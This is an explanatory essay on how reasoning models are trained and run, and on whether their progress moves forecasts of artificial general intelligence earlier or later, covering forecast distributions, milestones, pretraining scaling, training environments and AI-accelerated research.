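# Does progress in language-model reasoning mean AGI is nearer or further off?

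## What reasoning models are and what an AGI timeline says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and since late 2024 much of the disagreement has been about how to interpret reasoning models. These are language models that write out a long stretch of intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers train them to do this mainly on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the result.

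After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024, many people in AI concluded that AGI was closer than they had thought. By the second half of 2025, although the models had kept improving, forecasts put AGI further away than they had before reasoning models appeared, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and follows AI closely. Some forecasters brought AGI forward because of these models, others pushed it back, and a third group held that an old trend had simply continued. The explanation lies partly in what developers changed about the models and partly in what exactly people are forecasting.

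### How developers train and run a reasoning model

A small problem can illustrate the whole process. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? Adding the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 gives 53, but this counts the six multiples of 15 twice, so the correct answer is 47.

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it reduces −log p(next token | text so far), averaged over all the text. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a lot about numbers and what worked solutions look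 like but hasn't been trained specifically to give correct answers. Given the counting problem, it produces any plausible continuation, which could be 47, 53 or the next exercise on the sheet. Developers usually then train it on human judgements of its replies, which makes it a usable assistant.

What turns it into a reasoning model is *reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks*, which runs in a loop:

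1. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, say eight. They differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Suppose two attempts end in 47 and six in 53. The two score 1 and the six score 0.
3. The training procedure changes the parameters so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failed ones less so. In a common version, each attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average. The average here is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

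Then the loop moves on to another problem. Each attempt yields little information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the reward for one well-documented model, DeepSeek-R1, as purely outcome-based, meaning the developers gave no credit for sound intermediate steps. An attempt that reaches 47 by luck therefore gets the same boost as one that subtracts the overlap, and if one slip spoils the answer in an attempt with ten good lines, all of its lines become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. But over many problems, habits that raise the success rate (such as asking whether two lists overlap) get reinforced more often than lucky guesses. Epoch AI finds it remarkable that such a simple method led models to write long chains of thought, and that their reasoning improved predictably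 as the chains got longer.

The method needs a quick, easy way to check results. A proof assistant, software that verifies mathematical proofs, can check huge numbers of candidate proofs. But a robot arm loading a dishwasher takes minutes to produce one success or failure, and someone with training has to judge a video edit.

*Inference scaling* means spending more computation on each question when somebody uses the model, typically by letting the chain of thought run longer. It doesn't change the model's parameters. With a short chain of thought, even the trained model may add 33 and 20 and stop. If the chain runs longer, the model can try the method on a smaller case. From 1 to 15 there are five multiples of 3 and three of 5, which makes eight, but a count by hand finds only seven (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15) because 15 is a multiple of both. The model can then make the same correction for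 the full range and get 47.

Another way to use the computation is to run the model many times and keep the most common answer. If each run is independently right 60% of the time and the wrong runs all agree on 53, the majority of 25 runs is right about 85% of the time, for 25 times the computation. But at the 25% success rate in the training example above, the vote would settle on 53 almost every time. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. Longer chains of thought had a similar limitation in older models. Epoch AI says that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think for longer, and that this changed when developers applied RL.

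A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time the model answers a question. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its top model, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents and 100,000 cost $4.

### From o1 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released o1 around the time that the gains from scaling up pretraining seemed to be shrinking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that they had levelled off. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* discussed his remark alongside o1 and argued that progress was shifting to other parts of the process, so a plateau in pretraining didn't mean a plateau in AI. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Ege Erdil, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter,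 estimated that the RL phase cost only around $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was another early reasoning model. Successful chains of thought also proved useful as training text for later models, probably including some that answer without a chain of thought. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* described reasoning models as having been at the core of capability improvements for two years.

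Nearly every leading model now works this way. The three big US developers all released new flagships in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Google opened its model to consumers as well as to developers, businesses and scientists (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). OpenAI describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In early December Amazon added Ergo, a model for coding and professional work whose core components users can modify (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026).

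In at least two of these flagships, users can't switch the reasoning off. Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, according to TecAdmin, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's programming interface rejects any request that sets the model's reasoning effort to none. Users choose the amount instead. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of effort for the September version of Astra, from low to max. Gemini 4 Carbon has three, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). How good a model is therefore depends partly on how much computation the user is willing to buy.

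### A timeline is a distribution

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. In January 2025, for example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30% for 2028 to 2031, 30% for 2032 to 2040, and 20% for later or never. Her median, the date with half the probability on each side, is the end of 2031.

People mostly quote the median, and it leaves out a lot. A second forecaster could have the same median but put only 5% on the years to 2027 and 95% on AGI by the end of 2036. Asked when they expect AGI, the two would give the same answer. Yet the first thinks AGI within three years is four times as likely as the second does, and she also thinks a long wait is much more likely. They differ in the *tails*, the early and late ends of the distribution. Someone preparing for a sudden arrival should care more about the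 early tail than about the median. (Averaging over all the dates doesn't work well as a summary, because "never" has no date.)

A forecast date and the time remaining can also change by different amounts. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, expected strong AGI in July 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. About a year later, they expected it in November 2033. The date moved 28 months later, but because a year had passed, the time remaining grew by only 16 months, from about six and a half years to a little under eight.

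Forecasts given as a number of years away have the reverse problem. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years off, which meant 2028 to 2030. If he had given the same answer a year later, his view would have sounded unchanged, but the forecast date would have been a year later. And someone who says 2032 when asked in 2025, then 2033 when asked in 2027, has also moved the date a year later, but now thinks AGI is six years away instead of seven. Whether AGI has come nearer for this person depends on whether one means the date or the number of years remaining, and commentary on timelines often doesn't specify which.

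The date can move even when the only news is that AGI hasn't happened yet. Suppose the first forecaster reaches the end of 2027 without it. She has to drop the 20% she had placed on those years and scale the other 80% up to 100%. If she had spread her probability evenly over 2032 to 2040, her median shifts from the end of 2031 to the end of 2034. After three years of waiting, it is still seven years away, as it was when she started.

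### Forecasts of different milestones

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition. His claim and a Metaculus date of 2033 may not refer to the same thing, so the seven years between them do not necessarily measure a disagreement about timing. A person could agree with Brockman about everything Astra can do and still deny that it does nearly all the intellectual work people do.

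The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. Its *Automated Coder* milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Its *Superhuman AI Researcher* milestone is defined by comparison with the company's human researchers. Neither milestone requires an AI that can do unrelated work, such as negotiating a lease or running a school.

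Epoch AI's early-2025 essay sets an even narrower milestone, in mathematics. Given an arbitrary mathematical statement, an AI must find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often, on average, than any individual human mathematician could. The essay gave this roughly a 3 in 5 chance of happening by the end of 2027. It also predicted that AI able to operate a computer as reliably as an office worker would come significantly later, and that reasoning models wouldn't automate the whole of AI research in the next few years. The essay could seem either optimistic or sceptical about the pace of AI to someone who saw only one of these predictions.

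Some comparisons between milestones are still possible. If one milestone requires another, it can't be more probable by any given date, and its median can't come earlier. AGI in the broad sense more or less includes the ability to program, though a company's preference for its AI also depends on what the AI costs. So a forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2029 and one who expects AGI in 2033 may agree completely. If one expects AGI in 2032 and the other expects no Automated Coder until 2035, they disagree. The theorem prover and the Automated Coder have no such ordering, since an AI could reach either without the other.

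### Bottlenecks and updates

A *bottleneck* is a missing ability or resource without which AI can't reach AGI, whatever else improves. Continual learning is a common candidate. A new employee gets much better over the first few months in a job, but 80,000 Hours described AI systems in early 2026 as leveling off quickly. Another candidate is a resource, the supply of computer chips. Calling something a bottleneck is a stronger claim than calling it a weakness, because other abilities can sometimes make up for a weakness. If a model with no lasting memory could do the job just as well by keeping good notes, lasting memory wouldn't be a bottleneck.

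What counts as progress toward AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. According to the Epoch AI essay, automating all valuable work would still take breakthroughs in robotics, autonomy, long-term memory and multimodality (handling images, sound and video along with text). Robotics belongs on that list because a lot of valuable work is physical, but it may not belong there if AGI is defined by intellectual work.

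An *update* is a change in a forecast because of new evidence. It needn't move the whole distribution in one direction. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that he had come to expect AGI later after seeing that reasoning models' gains in mathematics and coding didn't spread to messier tasks as people had hoped. He had lost one route to unexpectedly fast progress, so the evidence mainly affected the early tail of his forecast. Forecasts also change for reasons that aren't updates. *AI 2027* later moved its dates out by one to two years after adding a factor that its first calculations had left out, which is that further improvements get harder to find as AI advances. That change corrected the forecast's own model and would have been needed whatever o1 and its successors could do.

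## The case that AGI is nearer

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) links this confidence to the arrival of o1 and o3. Both men had products to sell, but many people outside the companies also brought their forecasts forward. Their reasons amount to five arguments, and one can accept some without accepting the others.

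### An obstacle gave way

Before late 2024, people often doubted language models because they couldn't sustain long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one bad step ruins the result, a 20-step solution succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Researchers had tried adding search procedures that explore many continuations and pursue the promising ones, but Epoch AI says these brought only modest success. Researchers also didn't know whether reinforcement learning, which had produced superb Go-playing programs, would work on problems that need broad knowledge and some creativity.

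It worked quickly. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but others can't, even after half an hour with Google. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than guessing. In late 2024, o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with the PhDs, and o3 overtook them a few months later. The change could be this abrupt because small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long solution. A model that slips on one step in ten completes a 20-step solution about 12% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its slips, it is effectively at 95% per step and succeeds 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

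Some sceptics made specific claims. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the following year. But LeCun's claim was about physical common sense, and it failed before reasoning models existed. A more relevant puzzle comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that two years earlier he asked Amodei why language models, with all their knowledge, weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries.

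In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians believed about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* dots on a flat surface. According to Wiblin (2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*), the model laid out the possible ways of disproving the conjecture, worked through them until only one was left, and made that one succeed with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same route but gave up because it was so laborious.

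Patel says an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

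This brings AGI much closer only if multi-step reasoning was a large part of what the models lacked. About three years before the Riemann result, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. Models reached gold in 2025, and in mid-2026 Patel conceded in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson had been right. If AI keeps solving famous problems but still can't do most ordinary jobs, then the obstacle sceptics named was real but not the most important one.

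A broader version of the argument is that people are bad at identifying obstacles at all. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) slop, and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress in between on the abilities that agents supposedly lacked, such as continual learning. More data, computation and RL had made the models less likely to fail at each step, which was enough for well-specified programming work but, Wiblin also reports, not for running a café at a profit. The list of obstacles may therefore have been wrong for programming and right for other jobs.

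### New ways to spend computation

Until 2024, developers made models more capable mainly by using more computation to pretrain larger models on more text. RL on checkable tasks and inference scaling gave them two more ways to use computation to improve ability, and both started from a low level of computation. This is central to the case Epoch AI made in early 2025. DeepSeek's paper showed that reasoning improved steadily as the company used more computation for RL, which was still cheap.

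Suppose a company spends $1 million on RL, about what DeepSeek did, and $50 million on pretraining. Increasing RL tenfold would add $9 million, less than a fifth of the original total, while increasing pretraining tenfold would add $450 million and probably require a new data centre. So while RL is a small part of the budget, a company can increase it much faster than chips improve or data centres are built. Companies could also increase inference quickly, and OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it let the model think for up to 100 times longer.

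The two methods can also reinforce each other. If voting lifts a model from 60% to about 85% right, as in the counting example, the developer can train a new model to give the majority's answer in a single run. If the new model is then right 85% of the time, a vote of 25 of its runs is right more than 99.9% of the time, and the developer can train on those answers too. This example overstates the gain, because it assumes that the runs make independent mistakes and that training copies the vote perfectly. But DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go within days by a similar cycle of searching for better moves and then learning to play them without the search.

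How much this brings AGI forward depends on whether the returns hold up as RL budgets grow. Three tenfold increases take a budget from $1 million to $1 billion, and after that RL is no longer a small expense. Epoch AI expected much better results soon, as companies made the first few increases, and Erdil predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025.

Results published that August allow a fairly direct test of this argument. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with models perhaps already able to complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that progress on such tasks had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, although companies had scaled up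 RL a great deal. The argument that more RL speeds up progress was therefore right about the direction in 2025, but its bolder form was wrong about the size.

80,000 Hours describes how the argument could hold even if gains from RL run out. AI companies scale up one method until the returns diminish, then find another. They did this with pretraining, then with training on human feedback, then with reasoning. Epoch AI suggested that the next method could be training models to work in groups, so that a developer could add computation the way an organisation adds staff. This version of the argument is harder to test, since it predicts only that companies will find some new method. A couple of years in which capability gains slowed and no new method appeared would count strongly against it.

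### A higher ceiling

More computation is most useful if it lets a model do things it otherwise couldn't do at all. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, then with 300 tries and a reliable way to check the answers, it has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it has no chance on any single try, more tries won't help. Some people believe reinforcement learning (RL) gives models at least a small chance of solving some of these problems.

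A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but training on easier problems can prepare it to learn from harder ones. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so training on that problem is nearly useless. The developer instead trains the model on easier problems, where it picks up habits that also help with the hard one, such as trying small cases first. Once its success rate on the hard problem reaches 5%, about a third of the groups contain a success (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%), and the model can start learning from that problem directly. Learning to solve it may bring a still harder problem within range.

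Epoch AI saw a critical difference between pretraining, which relies on text people have already written, and reinforcement learning, which can reward an answer no person could have found and so has a better chance of producing superhuman performance. It compared the situation with the years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, when a rapid increase in computation surprised most forecasters. It used this reasoning to estimate a 3 in 5 chance of superhuman theorem proving by the end of 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 make that estimate look cautious, though they don't quite settle the forecast, which was about the success rate on arbitrary statements and not about a few famous ones.

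A proof that nobody had found before can't be a copy of an existing one, but it doesn't establish that RL gave the model the ability to find it. A better base model or an enormous number of attempts might explain the success instead. Wiblin points out that OpenAI never said how much computation it had spent on open problems before it succeeded with the unit distance problem. A cleaner test is to give a base model and its RL-trained version the same very large number of attempts. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained one can, RL has reduced the number of attempts needed without expanding the range of problems the model can solve.

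Even a much higher ceiling might apply to only part of the work that AGI has to do. Epoch AI limited its prediction to "pure reasoning tasks", for which the pretraining text contains plenty of relevant information and answers are easy to check. It thought these might include legal writing, financial modelling and theoretical science, since good work in these fields can be easy to recognise even when nobody can prove it correct. But it expected most economically valuable work to fall outside this category. Amodei is more optimistic. In February 2026, according to the paraphrase in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that models already show plenty of generalisation to tasks without checkable answers, and he gave a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years.

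### Success pays for larger systems

According to the investment argument, reasoning models help fund further pretraining, which news reports in late 2024 described as stalling, and so do not simply replace it. Reasoning makes models more useful, which attracts customers and investors, and their money pays for larger training systems. Developers can use those systems to pretrain larger base models as well as to do more RL.

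The models in use at the start of 2025 had taken up to about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, on systems drawing around 50 megawatts. Companies were on course to have one-gigawatt systems by the end of that year, which could train the models of 2026 with about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 50 times as many. After o3, it looked more plausible that companies would go further, building systems costing about $150 billion in 2026 or 2027 and training models with about 500 times the computation of those in use in early 2025. Companies need one to two years from deciding to build such a system to having a model trained on it. A disappointing model in 2024 therefore reflected older spending decisions, and companies could wait to see the models of 2026 before committing to the largest systems.

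Wiblin puts the AI industry's revenue in mid-2026 at over $50 billion a year and its capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. Larger base models also still seemed to help. He describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a new model trained from scratch and rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. It brought about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's own capability index, but the pace returned to normal over the next two months. He expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies have enough new chips for a bigger pretraining run.

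*AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error that pretraining reduces. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If perplexity stopped falling even as the training systems grew, the last step of the argument would fail, because there would be little reason to pretrain a larger model however much money was available.

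The earlier steps depend on investors, who have to pay for data centres years before the revenue comes in. Wiblin estimates that $600 billion of spending has to bring in about $600 billion a year to give a good return. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) covers Patel's discussion with Christiano, an AI researcher, of why revenue growth was slowing. *AI #196* reports that in the same month the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. That fall was tied up with the leadership of one chipmaker, so it isn't good evidence that demand for AI has weakened, as cancelled data centres would be.

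The investment argument raises the probability of AGI much more for the years up to about 2030 than for the rest of the 2030s. 80,000 Hours estimates that if current growth continues, AI will be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and electricity by 2032, and its inputs can't keep growing at the same rate after that. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore expect slower progress if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030.

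### The skills that AI research uses

AI companies had several reasons to concentrate on coding. Programs can check the results, businesses pay well for the product, and, as Wiblin notes, the companies badly want to automate their own research. Even if reasoning skills don't carry over to ordinary jobs, models that become good at AI research can help researchers develop whatever abilities are still missing. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours writes that a "digital worker" able to complete open-ended tasks could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times.

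In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel described himself as moderately bearish in the short term. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be no point in training them on one checkable skill after another. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, mainly because of mathematics, and expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

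The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that current systems can prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel largely accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about proofs mostly for the understanding they bring, so working through a long list of conjectures isn't worth much in itself. An AI company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why, and it can test one by running an experiment. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Before it was published in 2017, many researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, as a good way to pass information across long stretches of text. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. A persistent system that has read everything might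 find many more combinations of that kind.

This argument works only if well-specified, checkable work is the bottleneck in AI research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts that it is. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering within a few years and that experiments will become far easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature." Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. If companies automated nearly all of their engineering and their models improved no faster than before, Lambert would be right and the argument would fail.

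The best evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up AI development, though it comes from a single company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The range of uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

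Several forecasters shortened their timelines considerably in 2026 because of evidence of this kind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. After the METR report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Christiano told Patel there was a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year, a far broader milestone than Lifland's. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

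## The case that AGI is further off

In 2025, many people who expected AGI to take a long time agreed that reasoning models were a big advance. Patel, who later changed his mind, mainly because of mathematics, wrote that December that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he predicted that AGI would take another decade or two. He defined AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He and other sceptics accepted the test scores, but thought that the way companies had achieved them, or the kind of thinking they measured, was evidence against AGI arriving soon.

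### A stall in pretraining

For years the best argument for a short timeline was that larger pretraining runs kept producing better models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI then used a single base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, nearly all the improvement in OpenAI's models came from work done after pretraining. On this view, OpenAI would have built a larger base model if that would have brought the same improvement. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* concludes that anyone who expected AGI soon mainly because of pretraining, and who now thinks pretraining has stalled, should expect it much later.

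Good and bad news about scaling should move a forecast in opposite directions, but the two moves balance only after you weight each by how likely the news was. The essay leaves out this weighting when it compares the moves to Newton's third law and says they should be equal. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that scaling will keep working. She gives AGI by 2030 a 35% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so her overall probability is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. Good news would raise it by 5 points, but a stall would lower it by 20. The people who were most confident in pretraining therefore have the most to revise. The forecaster needn't go all the way down to 10%, though, because the success of reasoning models is also news, as the essay accepts.

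The usual evidence for a stall is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained it with nearly ten times as much computation as GPT-4, yet many people found it disappointing. OpenAI avoided calling it a frontier model and within months announced that it would withdraw it from its API. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, written when the model came out, took it as a sign that scaling was continuing, but that scaling pretraining alone would no longer bring the same kind of breakthrough.

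A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* calls GPT-4.5 very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It looked weak compared with the models people were using in early 2025, but companies had plausibly trained some of those with about a third as much computation as GPT-4.5, so that comparison shows only the effect of a threefold increase. The commenter expects the training systems of 2028 to 2030 to supply 120 to 250 times the computation of GPT-4.5, which amounts to between four and five more threefold increases. Five such increases could together produce a large gain, or each could produce only a slight one, so GPT-4.5 doesn't settle how much further scaling will help.

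GPT-4.5 also had to compete with reasoning models, though it wasn't one. Sceptics could fairly ask why OpenAI didn't turn its largest model into a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, the further training would have taken too much time or too much computation for experiments. The model's size was also a problem for the hardware. The commenter estimates that GPT-4.5 had about seven trillion parameters, which would take up seven terabytes at one byte each. The best widely available Nvidia server at the time held 1.5 terabytes, so a single copy of the model would have needed five servers. The racks that began to arrive in large numbers in 2025 hold 13.7 terabytes. On this account, scaling met a real but temporary obstacle, and OpenAI put off larger models because they were impractical in 2025.

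Another, simpler explanation for the switch is that RL was still so cheap that a company would have moved its effort there even if pretraining worked as well as ever.

A complete stall in pretraining became harder to believe in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Mythos brought a clear jump in capability. But a weaker version of the argument remains. Some of the gains from reasoning replaced gains that people had already expected from pretraining, so forecasters who were counting on those shouldn't count o1 as extra progress. And RL may not be able to replace pretraining for long if Toby Ord is right that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL compute.

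### A training environment for every skill

Suppose a company wants to teach its model to make pivot tables. The company needs a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model can click and type. It also needs raw data, an instruction to show revenue by region, and a grader, usually a program, that compares the result with a correct table. The copy of the program is called an *environment*, and the instruction and grader together are called a *task*.

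Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. Suppliers build imitations of Airbnb, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, a good copy of Slack perhaps $300,000, and a task usually $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Mathematics and coding came first, but office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is now one of the main areas of growth.

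The AI researcher Beren Millidge sees this spending as a clue to what the models lack. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to training data that matches the tasks people test. He likens Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to an equally bright child who has wandered in from the jungle.

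The work reminds Millidge of earlier expert systems, which specialists helped build by turning their knowledge into code. Now specialists write out examples of their reasoning for the model to imitate. He thinks a real AGI would have a core ability to learn that made this unnecessary, and that covering every human skill one by one would be extremely slow and expensive. This moved him only "slightly towards longer AI timelines", and he admits that he is relying on experience in the field without detailed data. He proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same amount of computation, to see whether changing the design or the data makes more difference.

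Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this training pointless, or they won't, which means AGI isn't close. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have some other small task tomorrow. It isn't worth building a training pipeline for each of these tasks, whereas a human assistant could learn them from a few corrections.

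Millidge's worry about expense is the weaker part of the argument. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion buys a million tasks, or a thousand for each of a thousand occupations. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026, so a leading company could afford a million tasks. Their interviewees did, however, find it hard to maintain quality as the number of tasks grew. The biologist's problem is different, because nobody can write the tasks for her lab in advance.

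One reply to Patel is that even a system that learned on the job would benefit from having common skills built in. If learning to use a spreadsheet took $50 of computation and a million customers needed the skill, building it in once for $1 million would save $49 million. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company.

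Another reply is that companies want revenue now. A company that expects AI that learns on the job within three years would still profit from an environment that costs $100 million and brings in $300 million before then. Its spending therefore doesn't show that it privately expects a long wait. Patel inferred such an expectation from the fact that companies teach models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill that automated AI research doesn't need, but companies can sell that skill to consultants. Spending on environments would be stronger evidence of a long wait if it could pay off only after ten years. Current spending is good evidence that today's models don't learn the way people do, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

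One reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested treating a whole population of AI systems as the learner. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, but 10,000 copies collect it at once and all of it goes into training the next version. The population then learns the skill ten times as fast as a person would. This works only where many copies can practise at the same time. The reader gave winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The biologist's slides are a milder case of this problem, because one lab may not have enough of them for thousands of copies to learn from.

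Whether the spending should change a forecast depends on what the forecast was based on. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argues that steady improvement in training environments is already part of the trend in AI progress. He was answering people who expected better environments to cause a sudden jump, but his point also limits Millidge's argument. A forecaster who extends the trend has already counted the experts' work, so she needn't change her date when she learns how much of it there was. A forecaster who took the same gains as a sign of a general ability to learn, and expected them to spread to untrained skills, should move her date later.

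### Generating thoughts and assessing them

A model might be able to learn any skill a company trained it on and still lack part of what thinking requires. In early 2025 Rafael Harth, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, divided intellectual work into generating thoughts and assessing them. Generation is unconscious, as when an idea pops into your head. Assessment is deliberate, as when you mull over an idea and gradually realise it was worse than it seemed. Harth thinks the brain has separate machinery for each, while language models have only a generator and can do some assessment by generating text about what they have already written. That would explain why they often resemble a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

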